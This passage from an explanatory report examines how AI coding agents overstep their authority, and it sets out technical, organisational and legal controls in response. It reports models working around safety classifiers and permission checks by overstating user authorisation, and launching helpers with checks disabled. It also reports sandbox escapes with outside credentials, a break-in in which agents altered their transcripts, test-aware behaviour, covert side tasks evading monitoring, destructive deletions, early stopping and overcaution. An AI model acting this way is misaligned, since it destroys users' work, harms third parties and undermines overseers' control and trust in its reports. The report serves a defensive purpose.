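The model receives the system prompt as text, along with the user's requests, the files the agent opens and the output of its commands. All of this influences the next command the model writes, but the prompt can't stop the computer from running that command. If the prompt forbids dropping a table and the model issues the command anyway, the database will drop the table if the access token permits it.

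Instructions also lose influence during long sessions, a problem Bui (2026) calls instruction fade-out in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*. To counteract it, OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, inserts a reminder just before the model makes the relevant decision, rather than relying on a rule given hours earlier. Bui still treats prompt rules as only one of five layers of protection. The other four, which include an approval system and a list of dangerous command patterns, are meant to work even if the model ignores its prompt.

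Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them, so a reminder in the prompt that deletion is serious would probably have changed little.

Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier models, according to its system card. But Anthropic also reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. In rare cases it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found that the model did these things to finish the user's task, not to pursue a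 goal of its own. The rule that one approval does not cover other contexts is meant to prevent the model from stretching a user's authorisation in this way, so operators should not rely on the prompt alone to enforce it.

Still, the wording of a prompt can change how often a model takes an action, though only software outside the model can block it. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. In 2025 tests, a phrase such as "act boldly" made Opus 4 more likely to take drastic steps.

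### Measuring destructive actions

The system card for Mythos Preview, the model that shut down other people's evaluation jobs, describes two tests dedicated to destructive behaviour. In one, Anthropic uses a synthetic backend, a set of simulated systems where a deletion seems to work but destroys nothing real. The other resamples Claude Code sessions to measure how often the model does something destructive from a given point.

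A deletion rate measured from moments chosen for their danger can't be used to predict how many files a company will lose next year. Suppose researchers pick 50 moments at which an agent once deleted something it should have kept, run a new model 20 times from each, and count 30 deletions. The rate is 3% of those runs, but most sessions never reach such a moment. The test is good for comparing two models, because both start from the same moments.

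OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, to handle a closely related problem. A simulated user edited the same files while the model worked, and OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. In OpenAI's test, the model avoided destructive actions about three-quarters of the time, somewhat more often than its previous coding model. The method is now more informative than the figure, because OpenAI has released several generations of models since then.

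Anthropic's clearest figures for successive models measure a different kind of overreach, the use of credentials or files from outside a sandbox, which is a closed environment for running programs safely. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which had no solution inside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Two smaller recent models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did so in 5.1% and 3.3%.

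The fall from 39% to 3.1% is encouraging, even though deletions were not counted in the test and using a credential from outside the sandbox destroys nothing by itself. The PocketOS agent could delete the volume only because it had picked up a token not meant for its task, so a model that leaves such tokens alone has fewer opportunities to do damage.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the earlier model, Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of the runs, but with so few runs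 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Having to break into a network also puts an agent under more pressure to overstep than preparing sales figures does.

In Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught the workarounds described above in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model responses). The same model left the sandbox in 21% of test scenarios, which contained much more temptation than ordinary work does. Monitoring also misses workarounds it doesn't recognise. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks without detection, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

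### When the model recognises a test

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real. If Claude does not manage this, the low rates may be partly an effect of testing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of the automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and 35% of those of Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed those choices.

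A rough calculation suggests that test awareness alone does not explain the improvement. The calculation assumes that models suspect a test as often in the sandbox scenarios as in the audits, and that they never leave the sandbox when they do. Mythos 5.1's escapes would then all fall in the 65% of scenarios where it does not suspect a test, a rate of 32% (21 ÷ 0.65). For Mythos 5.2 the rate would be 5.4% (3.1 ÷ 0.57), still a large drop. The first assumption is the weak point, because a sandbox with a suspicious hole in it may make models suspect a test more often than an audit does.

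### Stopping too early

Mythos 5.2 also sometimes does less than it is asked to do. According to its system card, as reported in *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*, the model ended 63% of medium-level sessions on open research tasks without running the experiment. In repeated coding tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium- and high-level sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

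The Russian report describes the levels as degrees of difficulty, but in the card they may refer to the effort setting, which controls how much work a model puts into a task. If so, the model may sometimes have stopped early because it was instructed to do less work.

An unfinished task usually does less harm than a deletion, because the user can start another session. This is true only if the model reports that it has stopped. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Stopping halfway through a database conversion can still leave the data inconsistent.

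These figures count work left unfinished for any reason, so they do not measure overcaution, which requires the model to have made its own rule. Overcaution can also make a model do too much, as some of the complaints of November 2026 suggest, because a model enforcing its own rule may remove things nobody asked it to touch. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that such unrequested initiative can look like sabotage to the project's owner. Training a model to be more careful in general might therefore increase some of the interference it was meant to prevent.

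### Does training against overreach cause early stopping?

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so results for one are a reasonable guide to the other. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, three measurements changed as follows:

| | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Went outside the weakened sandbox | 21% | 3.1% |
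| Left feasible coding work unfinished | 4% | 6–13% |
| Made a choice linked to awareness of a test | 35% | 43% |

The first change could plausibly have caused the second. Most of the sandbox scenarios had no permitted solution, so the right response was to give up and explain why. If Anthropic rewarded models for giving up in similar exercises during training, the new model may have learned to give up on tasks it could have finished.

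A comparison of two versions of one model is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic also changed other things between them. Its limits on the new model's AI research skills might explain some of the 63% on research tasks, but they are unlikely to explain much of the unfinished work in ordinary coding.

Opus 5.5 is a useful comparison because it lacks the recent training changes. It rarely left the sandbox, and Anthropic has seen overcaution in it too. This loosely fits the idea that restraint and early stopping occur together, but observing overcaution doesn't show how often the model leaves work undone.

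Other evidence suggests that the conflict is at least partly avoidable. Anthropic later found in tests that changes to the agent's instructions and to the software that runs it can reduce early stopping. Researchers would have to repeat the sandbox test with the same changes to learn whether they have drawbacks.

Help Net Security reports that the classifiers around Fable blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, while Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. This is an encouraging parallel for models that must judge which steps they are allowed to take. If a developer only makes a model quicker to back off, the model takes fewer forbidden steps but also abandons more permitted ones. Both errors can become rarer if the model gets better at telling the two apart.

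In a direct experiment, researchers would train two copies of one model identically, except that only one would practise staying inside a sandbox. They could then compare how much feasible work each copy left unfinished.

### Rare per response, common in total

Anthropic's figure for workarounds, fewer than 0.01% of completions, sounds negligible. Suppose the rate is exactly 0.01%, or one response in 10,000, and that a long coding session contains 200 responses. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one workaround in a session is

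1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A provider that hosts a million such sessions a day would then have workarounds in about 20,000 of them. Most would do no harm, because the agent was only trying to finish its task. If one in 100 destroyed something the user wanted to keep, 200 users would lose work each day.

The agent would still seem safe to any one of those users. A developer who ran five sessions a day would lose work about once in 5,000 sessions, or once every four years. She can therefore learn little about the risk from her own experience, and she has little reason to check her backups. The provider can see all the cases together, and so can an operator with thousands of employees.

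A safer model may not reduce total losses. thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos* that people give a more capable model larger and more important tasks and supervise it less. If the next model in this example made such mistakes a third as often, but customers ran five times as many sessions, the number of users who lost work would rise from 200 a day to about 330.

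## How can a design settle who may authorise what?

Even a model that rarely oversteps will do so somewhere every day, so an operator needs controls that still work when the model misjudges its authority. These controls belong in software that the model can't change. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends several of them in interim advice published on August 20, 2026, which it plans to replace with formal guidance. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone. For higher-risk uses, it wants named people to be responsible for what an agent does.

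Some organisations may not need an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which US agencies helped to write, suggests that dropping a low-value repetitive process may be less risky than giving it to an agent.

### Credentials that are narrow and expire

The retailer's agent only has to read the night's orders. A suitable token would give it read-only access to the order table and expire at 8 a.m. With that token, the agent couldn't delete the table, whatever it concluded about the blank names. A copy left in a configuration file would be useless after 8 a.m., unlike last year's maintenance token, which still worked and had full rights.

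The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and credentials that last no longer than necessary. It also suggests using a proxy, a program that adds the credential to each request so that the agent never receives it. This prevents the agent from using the credential elsewhere, but a harmful request will still go through if the proxy accepts it.

A token's expiry date limits how long an agent can do damage, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so the token's scope matters more. An operator can't make the scope narrower than the service allows. Railway's customers could restrict a token to one project, but apparently not to changing web domains. Narrow scope also helps little when the task includes deleting things. An agent that clears out old files needs permission to delete files, so something else has to decide which ones.

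### Proposing, authorising and executing

*Parallax* puts an agent's model in a process that can propose actions but can't open files or run commands. A separate process checks each proposal and carries out those that pass. The checks start with fixed rules and pattern-matching classifiers, and unclear cases go to a different language model or to a person. If a check crashes, the system blocks the action. Each time it starts, the model's process tries to write a file and open a forbidden connection, and the system won't run if either attempt succeeds.

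The developer tested this design by assuming that an attacker already controlled the model and sending harmful commands straight to the checks. With default settings, the checks blocked all but about three of the 280 harmful commands (98.9%) and blocked no harmless ones. They don't take into account what the user wanted, so they treat a deletion the same whether the user or a hidden instruction requested it. This means an attacker can't get a deletion approved by inventing a reason for it, but the checks may also allow the deletion of an ordinary file that the user needed.

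The checking program also needs a rule for combining evidence. Suppose a firm gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three warning signs (no backup, an outdated test and an unusual hour) and refuses any deletion that scores 0.6 or more. A deletion with no backup scores only 0.5 if the other signs are absent, so it goes ahead. GuardedAct's formula had a similar flaw, since a small blast radius could offset irreversibility. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes mandatory conditions instead. If any condition fails, or the system can't verify it, the agent may not act, even if everything else looks good.

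Zabolotnii compared the two methods on 174 invented cases in which a coding agent wanted to write a file. With example weights, the score let through 56 of the 63 faulty actions it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. It matched the mandatory conditions after Zabolotnii adjusted it with hindsight. For yes-or-no warning signs that each sometimes occur alone, Zabolotnii shows that the two methods always agree only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. In the example above, the threshold could be at most 0.2, so any one sign would be enough for a refusal.

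A model from another company then wrote 124 more cases without seeing the conditions. The mandatory conditions and the adjusted score each let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions, because neither had a detector for those faults. If a firm doesn't think to check for a backup, combining its other checks differently won't reveal that one is missing.

### Approving one exact action

After a person approves an action, the agent may change it before carrying it out, or the files may change in the meantime. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), by Wu, Zhang and colleagues at the security company Havenlon, specifies an approval that covers one exact action. The agent first has to write out the action with every detail that affects the result. A program then checks it against the organisation's policies and the evidence they require. Evidence that is missing, out of date or contradictory doesn't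 count. If everything passes, the system can issue an execution grant, a permission that works once, expires and can be withdrawn. The system checks the conditions again when the grant is used.

Suppose an engineer approves deleting the version of the name-cleaning program that a colleague saved at 18:40. If the colleague saves a new version at 18:55, the approval no longer applies and the agent has to ask again. Similarly, in Zabolotnii's design, an approval lapses if the action, its circumstances or the rules change before the agent acts.

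Wu and colleagues tested their specification on money transfers. All 49 of their basic checks gave the specified result. In each of 100 further trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once and exactly one succeeded, so copies of an agent couldn't use one approval twice. They say these tests show that a program can carry out the specification, not that it is ready for production. A grant also can't establish that the evidence was true or that the person wanted the right thing.

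Shell commands, the text instructions that agents use to operate a computer, are particularly difficult to authorise. A person might approve the command "bash cleanup.sh", which runs a script. If someone then edits the script, or a folder now contains a link to live files, the same command would delete something else, but an approval tied only to the command would still be valid. The approval therefore has to cover the list of files that will be deleted. If the software can't work out that list in advance, it can first run the script on a copy of the files and show the approver the result.

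For permanent deletion, a firm can require two people to approve the same exact list of what will be deleted. This protects against one careless or dishonest employee. In the experiment with simulated office tasks described earlier, participants approved 46% of the actions they hadn't requested. If two such people decided independently, both would approve about 21% of such actions (0.46 × 0.46). But they would read the same prompt, and the second might trust the first, so the real figure could be close to 46%. The firm can choose a second person who uses the data and hide the first person's answer from them. It also has to stop accomplices from approving each other's requests, as the two dismissed brothers who deleted 96 databases could have done.

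### A saved copy and a waiting period

Even a careful approver makes mistakes, so it helps to keep a copy of any file that is about to change. *Parallax* saves a snapshot before overwriting or deleting a file, and stores it where the model can't reach it. The user can restore the file with one command. By default, the system keeps up to 100 snapshots for up to 30 days.

The system can save a copy of a file only if it can detect beforehand that an action will affect that file. This is easy when the agent asks to delete a named file, and hard when it asks to run a script that finds its own targets. The limit of 100 snapshots could also be a problem. The agent in the September case deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. If it had deleted them one at a time through such a system, with a snapshot for each, newer snapshots would have displaced the first ones in under a second. A firm should therefore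 count a mass deletion as one event, or stop the agent when the space for copies runs out. Snapshots cannot undo an email or a payment. *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible acts outside the system.

Soft deletion serves the same purpose without a separate copy, but a firm depends on its hosting company for it. Railway's 48-hour delay now covers volumes that programs delete, though a database command that empties every table still takes effect at once. Two days is also short for a small firm. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, the delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work.

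After its own incident, Replit announced the separation of development and production databases. Separation keeps the agent away from live data while it develops a program, whereas Railway's delay lets people recover data after a mistake. A customer needs both, since separation doesn't protect against an agent whose job is to maintain the production database.

Keeping a copy is a problem if someone deleted the data for a good reason. If customers asked the retailer to erase their details, for example, a snapshot would still contain them. The copy also needs an expiry date, and few people should be able to open it.

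### Powers that lapse

An agent with emergency powers can do more than usual for a short time, but it is difficult to make sure that the emergency ends. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) sets a deadline for every unconfirmed change. The system it describes prepares a procedure for undoing the change, then puts the new software into service provisionally, for instance in a robot. The system must confirm or undo the change by the deadline.

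If something fails in the meantime, the system undoes the change before writing the outcome in its log. This order prevents the log from reporting a successful rollback that never happened. Qin and colleagues caused 1,200 failures at 12 points in the process. In all 600 trials that used their method, the log matched the software actually running. In the other 600, the system left the new software running after a failure, and the log was right in only 200. If the undo itself fails, the system records the failure and a person has to resolve it. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the whole program stops partway through the undo.

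Under this method, a halted job would restart at the deadline unless someone had confirmed the halt. OpenAI uses the opposite default for its most severe monitoring alerts. According to Gulf News, the company's rule is to pause the activity concerned unless staff show that the alert is a false alarm within half an hour of receiving it.

The right default depends on the job. If a job may be destroying customer records, it should stay stopped, since a restart could do more damage than a long wait. If a job has to pay salaries by 6 a.m., restarting it after half an hour may be better. The owner can choose the default when scheduling the job. In both cases, the agent's permission to halt further jobs should lapse, and someone should be assigned to review each use of that permission on the next working day.

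### Logs the agent can't alter

A review needs a reliable record. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation which found that agents in that incident had looked for ways to tamper with their transcripts and, in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, had altered what their tools reported.

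*Parallax* blocks the model's access to its log and links the entries with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if the data changes. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so if someone alters the tenth entry, it no longer matches the hash in the eleventh. Someone who could rewrite the whole log could recompute every hash, so a copy of the latest one has to be kept where that person can't reach it.

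Hua and colleagues' system sends the user a signed fingerprint after every log entry and regularly posts one on a public blockchain. These records support a kind of insurance. The company that provides the agent deposits money and makes specific promises, such as that the agent won't take destructive actions without permission. A user who thinks the agent has broken a promise files a claim and puts down a small sum, which they lose if the claim fails. The company then has three days to hand over the log. An independent verifier checks whether the log matches the fingerprints and whether the agent kept the promise. If the log is missing or has been changed, the user wins.

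In three sets of test tasks, the method detected 63.6% of the runs in which an agent had broken a rule. This rose to 79.8% when the software recorded users' permissions and other relevant facts in a fixed format instead of leaving them in the conversation. The method also wrongly flagged about 7% of the runs without a violation. If the verifier upheld 7% of unfounded claims, the company would have to keep the payout below about 13 times the deposit to stop a dishonest user from profiting by filing a claim after every session.

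Here too, the log shows only what passes through the agent's tools, so it might record that the agent ran a script but not which files the script deleted. Hua and colleagues also assume that the company installed the recording software correctly. The payout is fixed beforehand, so it may be far less than the user lost. It is still more dependable than a refund that depends on the chief executive's goodwill, which is what Lemkin had after the Replit deletion.

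### PegasusAI Studio

Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a working system that uses several of these controls. Scientists use it to run large computations on shared computers, with AI agents that write the programs and repair failed runs. It has three levels of approval:

- At "assist", the agent only answers questions and suggests changes, and the user makes them.
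- At "approve", the default, the agent makes changes itself but needs permission for the riskier ones.
- At "autopilot", the agent acts without asking.

At the default level, the agent may edit files in the user's project folders without a prompt. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because the settings that control its permissions could be there. It must also ask each time it submits a computation to the shared machines, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands. Thareja and colleagues have not moved any kind of action to autopilot. They first want evidence that agents can carry out that kind of action reliably without correction.

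One test repeated the processing behind the first image of a black hole. Two runs failed because their software packages had not been built properly. With the user's approval, an agent rebuilt the packages and submitted the work again, and all 55 jobs succeeded. This took less than an hour from the first failure and required two messages from the user, so approval need not slow such work much when the user is present. But the system's developers chose the examples and, with their collaborators, have been its main users. They don't claim that any institution relies on it in production.

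Studio departs from the NCSC's advice on one point, by running its agents under the user's own identity. An agent therefore can't do anything the user couldn't do. But the scheduler records the agent's jobs as the user's, which makes it harder to find out after an accident whether the scientist or the agent gave a command. Studio records the text of an agent's commands in its central store only for users who have agreed to it. A firm can set the same limit on agents and also record who gave each command by giving each agent its own identity, with no rights beyond those of the user it works for.

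### An authority table for a 50-person firm

Now suppose that the night-time job runs at a software firm with 50 employees that manages orders for shops. One engineer is on call each night. The firm could set out who may authorise what in a table like this one, though the periods and limits are only examples:

| Action | Who may order it | May the AI act alone? | Time limit | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
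| Halt a job and its schedule | The job's owner or the engineer on call | Yes, if a written trigger applies; at most three jobs a night | 12 hours, unless a person ends or extends it | Owner and engineer, at once | Owner or engineer can restart it |
| Undo a change | The owner of the code or data | Only for code, when tests trace a failure to the change | None; the change stays on record | Author, at once, with the test results | Team lead, the same working day |
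| Disable an account | Head of security or the engineer on call | Only on signs of a break-in; one account a night | 12 hours, unless a person extends it | Account holder, by phone; head of security | A director who didn't order it |
| Soft-delete | The owner | Only its own temporary files | 30 days to restore | Owner, at once and a week before the end | Owner can restore it |
| Permanently delete | The owner and someone from another team | Never | After soft deletion; approval lasts 15 minutes | Everyone who used the data recently, a week before | Any of them can block it until a director decides |

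The owner is the person responsible for the job, code or data, or their team lead if they are away. A trigger has to be something that software outside the model can measure, such as a job blanking more than 1,000 rows a minute in a shared table. The model can request a halt, but the authorising program measures the trigger itself before issuing a grant for that one job.

Some things have to be entirely off limits to the AI, including the backup jobs, the log and any command to shut the AI down. The firm also needs an emergency account that the AI can't disable, because otherwise a false alarm could lock out the only engineer who is awake.

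In the last row, the appeal has to come before the action. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also calls for explicit approval before an agent deletes data, but the table goes further and requires a second person.

A new firm might begin more cautiously by trying out autonomous agents in office hours, when more people are watching, before letting them run at night, as the NCSC suggests. An automatic halt is least useful in office hours, because someone can respond quickly, but this is a good time to find out how often it triggers wrongly. The NCSC has also outlined a way to rate the risk of defensive actions, so that organisations can automate the safest ones first. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, these are often actions that only advise a person.

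### The night-time job under the table

At 2:14 a.m. the agent preparing the sales figures reports the blank names and asks for a halt. The authorising program measures about 3,000 blanked rows a minute, above the trigger, and stops the job. It also switches off the 3 a.m. restart. The colleague and the engineer on call both get a message with the job's name, the trigger, the number of rows, and a note that the cause is unknown.

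The engineer answers at 2:30. If she finds the legal department's request to erase those customers' details, she restarts the job, and the mistaken halt has delayed it by 16 minutes. If she finds nothing, she leaves the job stopped. If she sleeps through the message, the halt lasts until 2:14 in the afternoon, by which time the colleague should be at work. Twelve hours might not be long enough on a weekend, so the firm should have the system phone a second person when the first doesn't respond.

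The agent may not restore the names, because the table doesn't allow it to undo changes to data. Nobody needs to restore them that night, since the damage has stopped. In the morning the owner of the order table can copy only the names from the midnight backup, so as not to lose orders placed since then. The owner should talk to the colleague first, because if the erasure request was real, restoring the names would bring back details that customers had asked the firm to remove.

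The agent has no authority to delete the colleague's code, even in a way that can be undone, and a halted job does no harm if its code stays on the disk. If the halt was a mistake, the colleague can ask for a change to the trigger, such as an exception for jobs that carry the number of an erasure request. The authorising program would have to look up that number in the legal department's records, because an agent or an attacker could invent one.

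### The cost in delay

Most of the waiting in this table applies to deletion, where it takes little staff time or money. If the firm permanently deletes something once a week and two people each spend ten minutes checking it, the checks take about 17 hours of staff time a year. If the firm soft-deletes two terabytes of data a month and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping the data for 30 days costs about $40 a month.

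Waiting does more harm when the action is a halt than when it is a deletion. *Parallax* refuses any request that nobody answers within 300 seconds. Under Zabolotnii's rules, an action that needs review has to wait or stop if no qualified reviewer is available. Both defaults rest on the idea that blocking an action is safer than allowing it. That is true of a deletion, but blocking a halt lets the damage continue. At 3,000 rows a minute, a five-minute wait would lose 15,000 names. The table therefore authorises the halt in advance, with a narrow trigger, instead of requiring approval at the time.

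Some systems have to act in less than a second. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* gives the example of an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. Nobody can approve each isolation in that time, so the people in charge have to decide beforehand which substations the system may cut off and for how long.

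Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls it an "inconvenient truth" that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers, who don't mind breaking things. Attackers can let an agent act without a second approval, but if defenders do the same, a forged alarm could make their own agent delete the data. Chismon wants research into proving that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk, so that organisations can safely automate more of them.

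### Who may change the table

Anyone who can edit the table can give themselves, or an agent, any authority it doesn't grant. The agent must therefore be unable to edit it. *Parallax* protects its main configuration files with rules built into the program, so no setting can turn off the protection.

To divide authority among people, the firm can follow the two levels of policy that Wu and colleagues describe for execution grants. The directors set the basic rules, such as the ban on permanent deletion by the AI. Team leads can add conditions for their own data but can't remove any. For instance, the database team could forbid automatic halts during the monthly billing run but couldn't let the agent empty old tables. A change that reduces the AI's authority can take effect at once, but one that expands it should need approval from two people, at least one of them from outside the team that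 wants it, and should take effect only on the next working day.

The firm should also ask for evidence before it extends the AI's authority, as the developers of PegasusAI Studio do. A small firm collects such evidence slowly. If the AI has halted 60 jobs, none by mistake, the true rate of false halts could still be as high as 5%. At one halt a week, 60 halts would take more than a year. By then the provider will probably have replaced the model, and the old model's record may be of little use in predicting how the new one behaves.

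During a real attack, a limit of three halts a night may be too low. The engineer on call could be allowed to raise it for one hour, with an automatic message to the directors and a review the next day. This shouldn't apply to the rows on deletion, because the second signature is there to protect an engineer who is exhausted at 3 a.m.

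## What does the law require?

Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws for other problems. They aimed the US and UK computer crime acts at hackers, and the EU's rules on suspended accounts mainly at social networks and online shops. Courts have only begun to apply these laws to AI agents, and none appears to have decided a claim over data that an agent deleted.

### Is it a crime to delete someone's data unasked?

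The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Under its text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, damage means any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems, so halting a job could count as well as deleting its code. A person commits an offence by doing any of the following:

- sending a command that intentionally causes damage without authorisation
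- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, even without recklessness

An agent usually works in a system that its user or operator has given it access to. In that case, only the first offence can apply, and it requires intent to cause damage.

In a case about a human employee, a federal appeals court explained what "without authorisation" means for insiders. Michael Thomas managed the computer systems of ClickMotive, a software company, and had full access to them. Angry that the company had dismissed a friend, he spent a weekend deleting more than 600 files, disabling backups and sabotaging remote access, which cost the company over $130,000. He argued that he had authorisation because deleting files and taking systems offline were part of his job. Judge Costa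 (2017), in *United States of America v. Michael Thomas*, rejected this argument, holding that the Act covers intentional damage by anyone who had no permission for "that particular act of damage", even if they were allowed to delete other things.

Under the ruling, access is legally distinct from authority, so an operator couldn't defend a deliberate deletion by pointing out that its agent held a token with full rights. But the case against Thomas also rested on his intent. He told the FBI that he was frustrated and wanted to make his successor's job harder, and witnesses testified that a novice's mistakes would not have looked like what he did. There is no comparable evidence of intent in the PocketOS deletion, where the agent apparently mistook a production volume for a test one.

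An AI model also can't be the offender. The Act's definition of a person includes individuals, companies and other legal entities, so a prosecutor would have to show that the user, the operator or the provider had the required intention. The headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarizes a recent appeals ruling as finding that an AI agent can't violate hacking law but the person behind it might.

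This has an odd result for the three kinds of case. If an agent makes a mistake, usually nobody intended the damage. If a model decides to work against its user, there may be something like an intention, but the model is not a legal person. The only case in which somebody at a company clearly meant the deletion to happen is when an agent enforces a rule, and then the company will reply that the user agreed to the rule.

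The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is broader in that section 3 covers a person who was only reckless about impairing a program or hindering access to data, even temporarily. Causing an act counts as doing it. But the person must also have known, at the time, that the act was unauthorised. An analyst who tells an agent to "act boldly" and leaves it running overnight may be reckless about the damage. To convict him, a prosecutor would still have to prove he knew he was causing an unauthorised act, which is difficult if he never imagined that the agent would touch a colleague's code.

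Consent is also a poor fit. Under section 17, consent must come from whoever is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done, who need not be the person who wrote the code. If the retailer allowed its agent to delete the sleeping colleague's program, the deletion would probably be authorised, even if she lost a month's work.

Agents that break into other companies' systems raise a harder question, because the two US offences based on unauthorised access might then apply. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a law firm note on Mondaq, argued that a company could be liable for recklessness if it deliberately removes safeguards while leaving a route to the internet. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, doubts that a criminal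 case would succeed. Calo's view fits the wording of the offence better, because it requires intentional access as well as recklessness about the damage. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators of AI agents.

### Can the user get compensation?

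Victims can also sue under the US Act, but they too must prove an offence. They must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. PocketOS could probably have reached that sum, since the cost of restoring data and the revenue lost during an interruption both count. Victims have two years to sue. However, Congress ruled out suits under this Act for negligent software design, which is the complaint many users of a coding agent would have.

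Users can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but they would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a company exercise, the employer would be liable even if it had hired and trained the employee with care. But an AI model is not an employee, Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, so a victim has to prove that the company or its staff were themselves careless. The company holds much of the evidence.

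Weil considers what would happen if the law did treat a model like an employee. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who works the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. By analogy, a company would be liable for a model that used bad means to finish its task, but probably not for one that pursued a goal of its own. Victims would then have the weakest claim in the cases people fear most. Weil prefers to hold AI companies liable even when they have been careful, as the law does with keepers of wild animals.

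For now, liability depends largely on whether a company could have foreseen the damage. Calo expects this to become easier to prove now that such incidents have occurred, which should help users who lose data, too. After the Replit and PocketOS deletions, a provider can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable that an agent would delete a production database. But courts will also consider the user's own carelessness, such as failing to keep a backup. In the United States, courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties to a contract, and they disagree about whether lost data counts as property damage.

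The contract usually favors the company. Software providers commonly disclaim responsibility for lost data and cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over some period, such as the past year. A customer who pays $100 a month and loses $50,000 of work might recover only $1,200. But in the UK, a company may have to show that a cap in its standard terms is reasonable before a court will enforce it, and French and German courts generally don't enforce caps when the company was grossly negligent.

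A new EU product liability directive will give consumers a stronger claim. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. If a defective product destroys an individual's data, they won't need to prove negligence, and the maker can't exclude its liability by contract. The directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so it would protect a family's photographs but not a car rental firm's bookings.

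Few users have tested these rules in court. Live Science reports that after the PocketOS deletion, Crane wrote that the company had contacted legal counsel, but Railway then restored the data and no suit seems to have followed. No settlement over data deleted by an AI agent appears to be public. The nearest precedent is Amazon's settlement over the Kindle books, but Amazon had deliberately ordered that deletion.

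The most important pending case concerns the Hugging Face break-in. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which don't require him to prove that anyone intended the attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces this problem and that the suit singles the company out. A ruling would not settle who pays for a deleted database, but it could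 influence which precautions courts consider reasonable.

### What does a provider owe a user whose work it stops?

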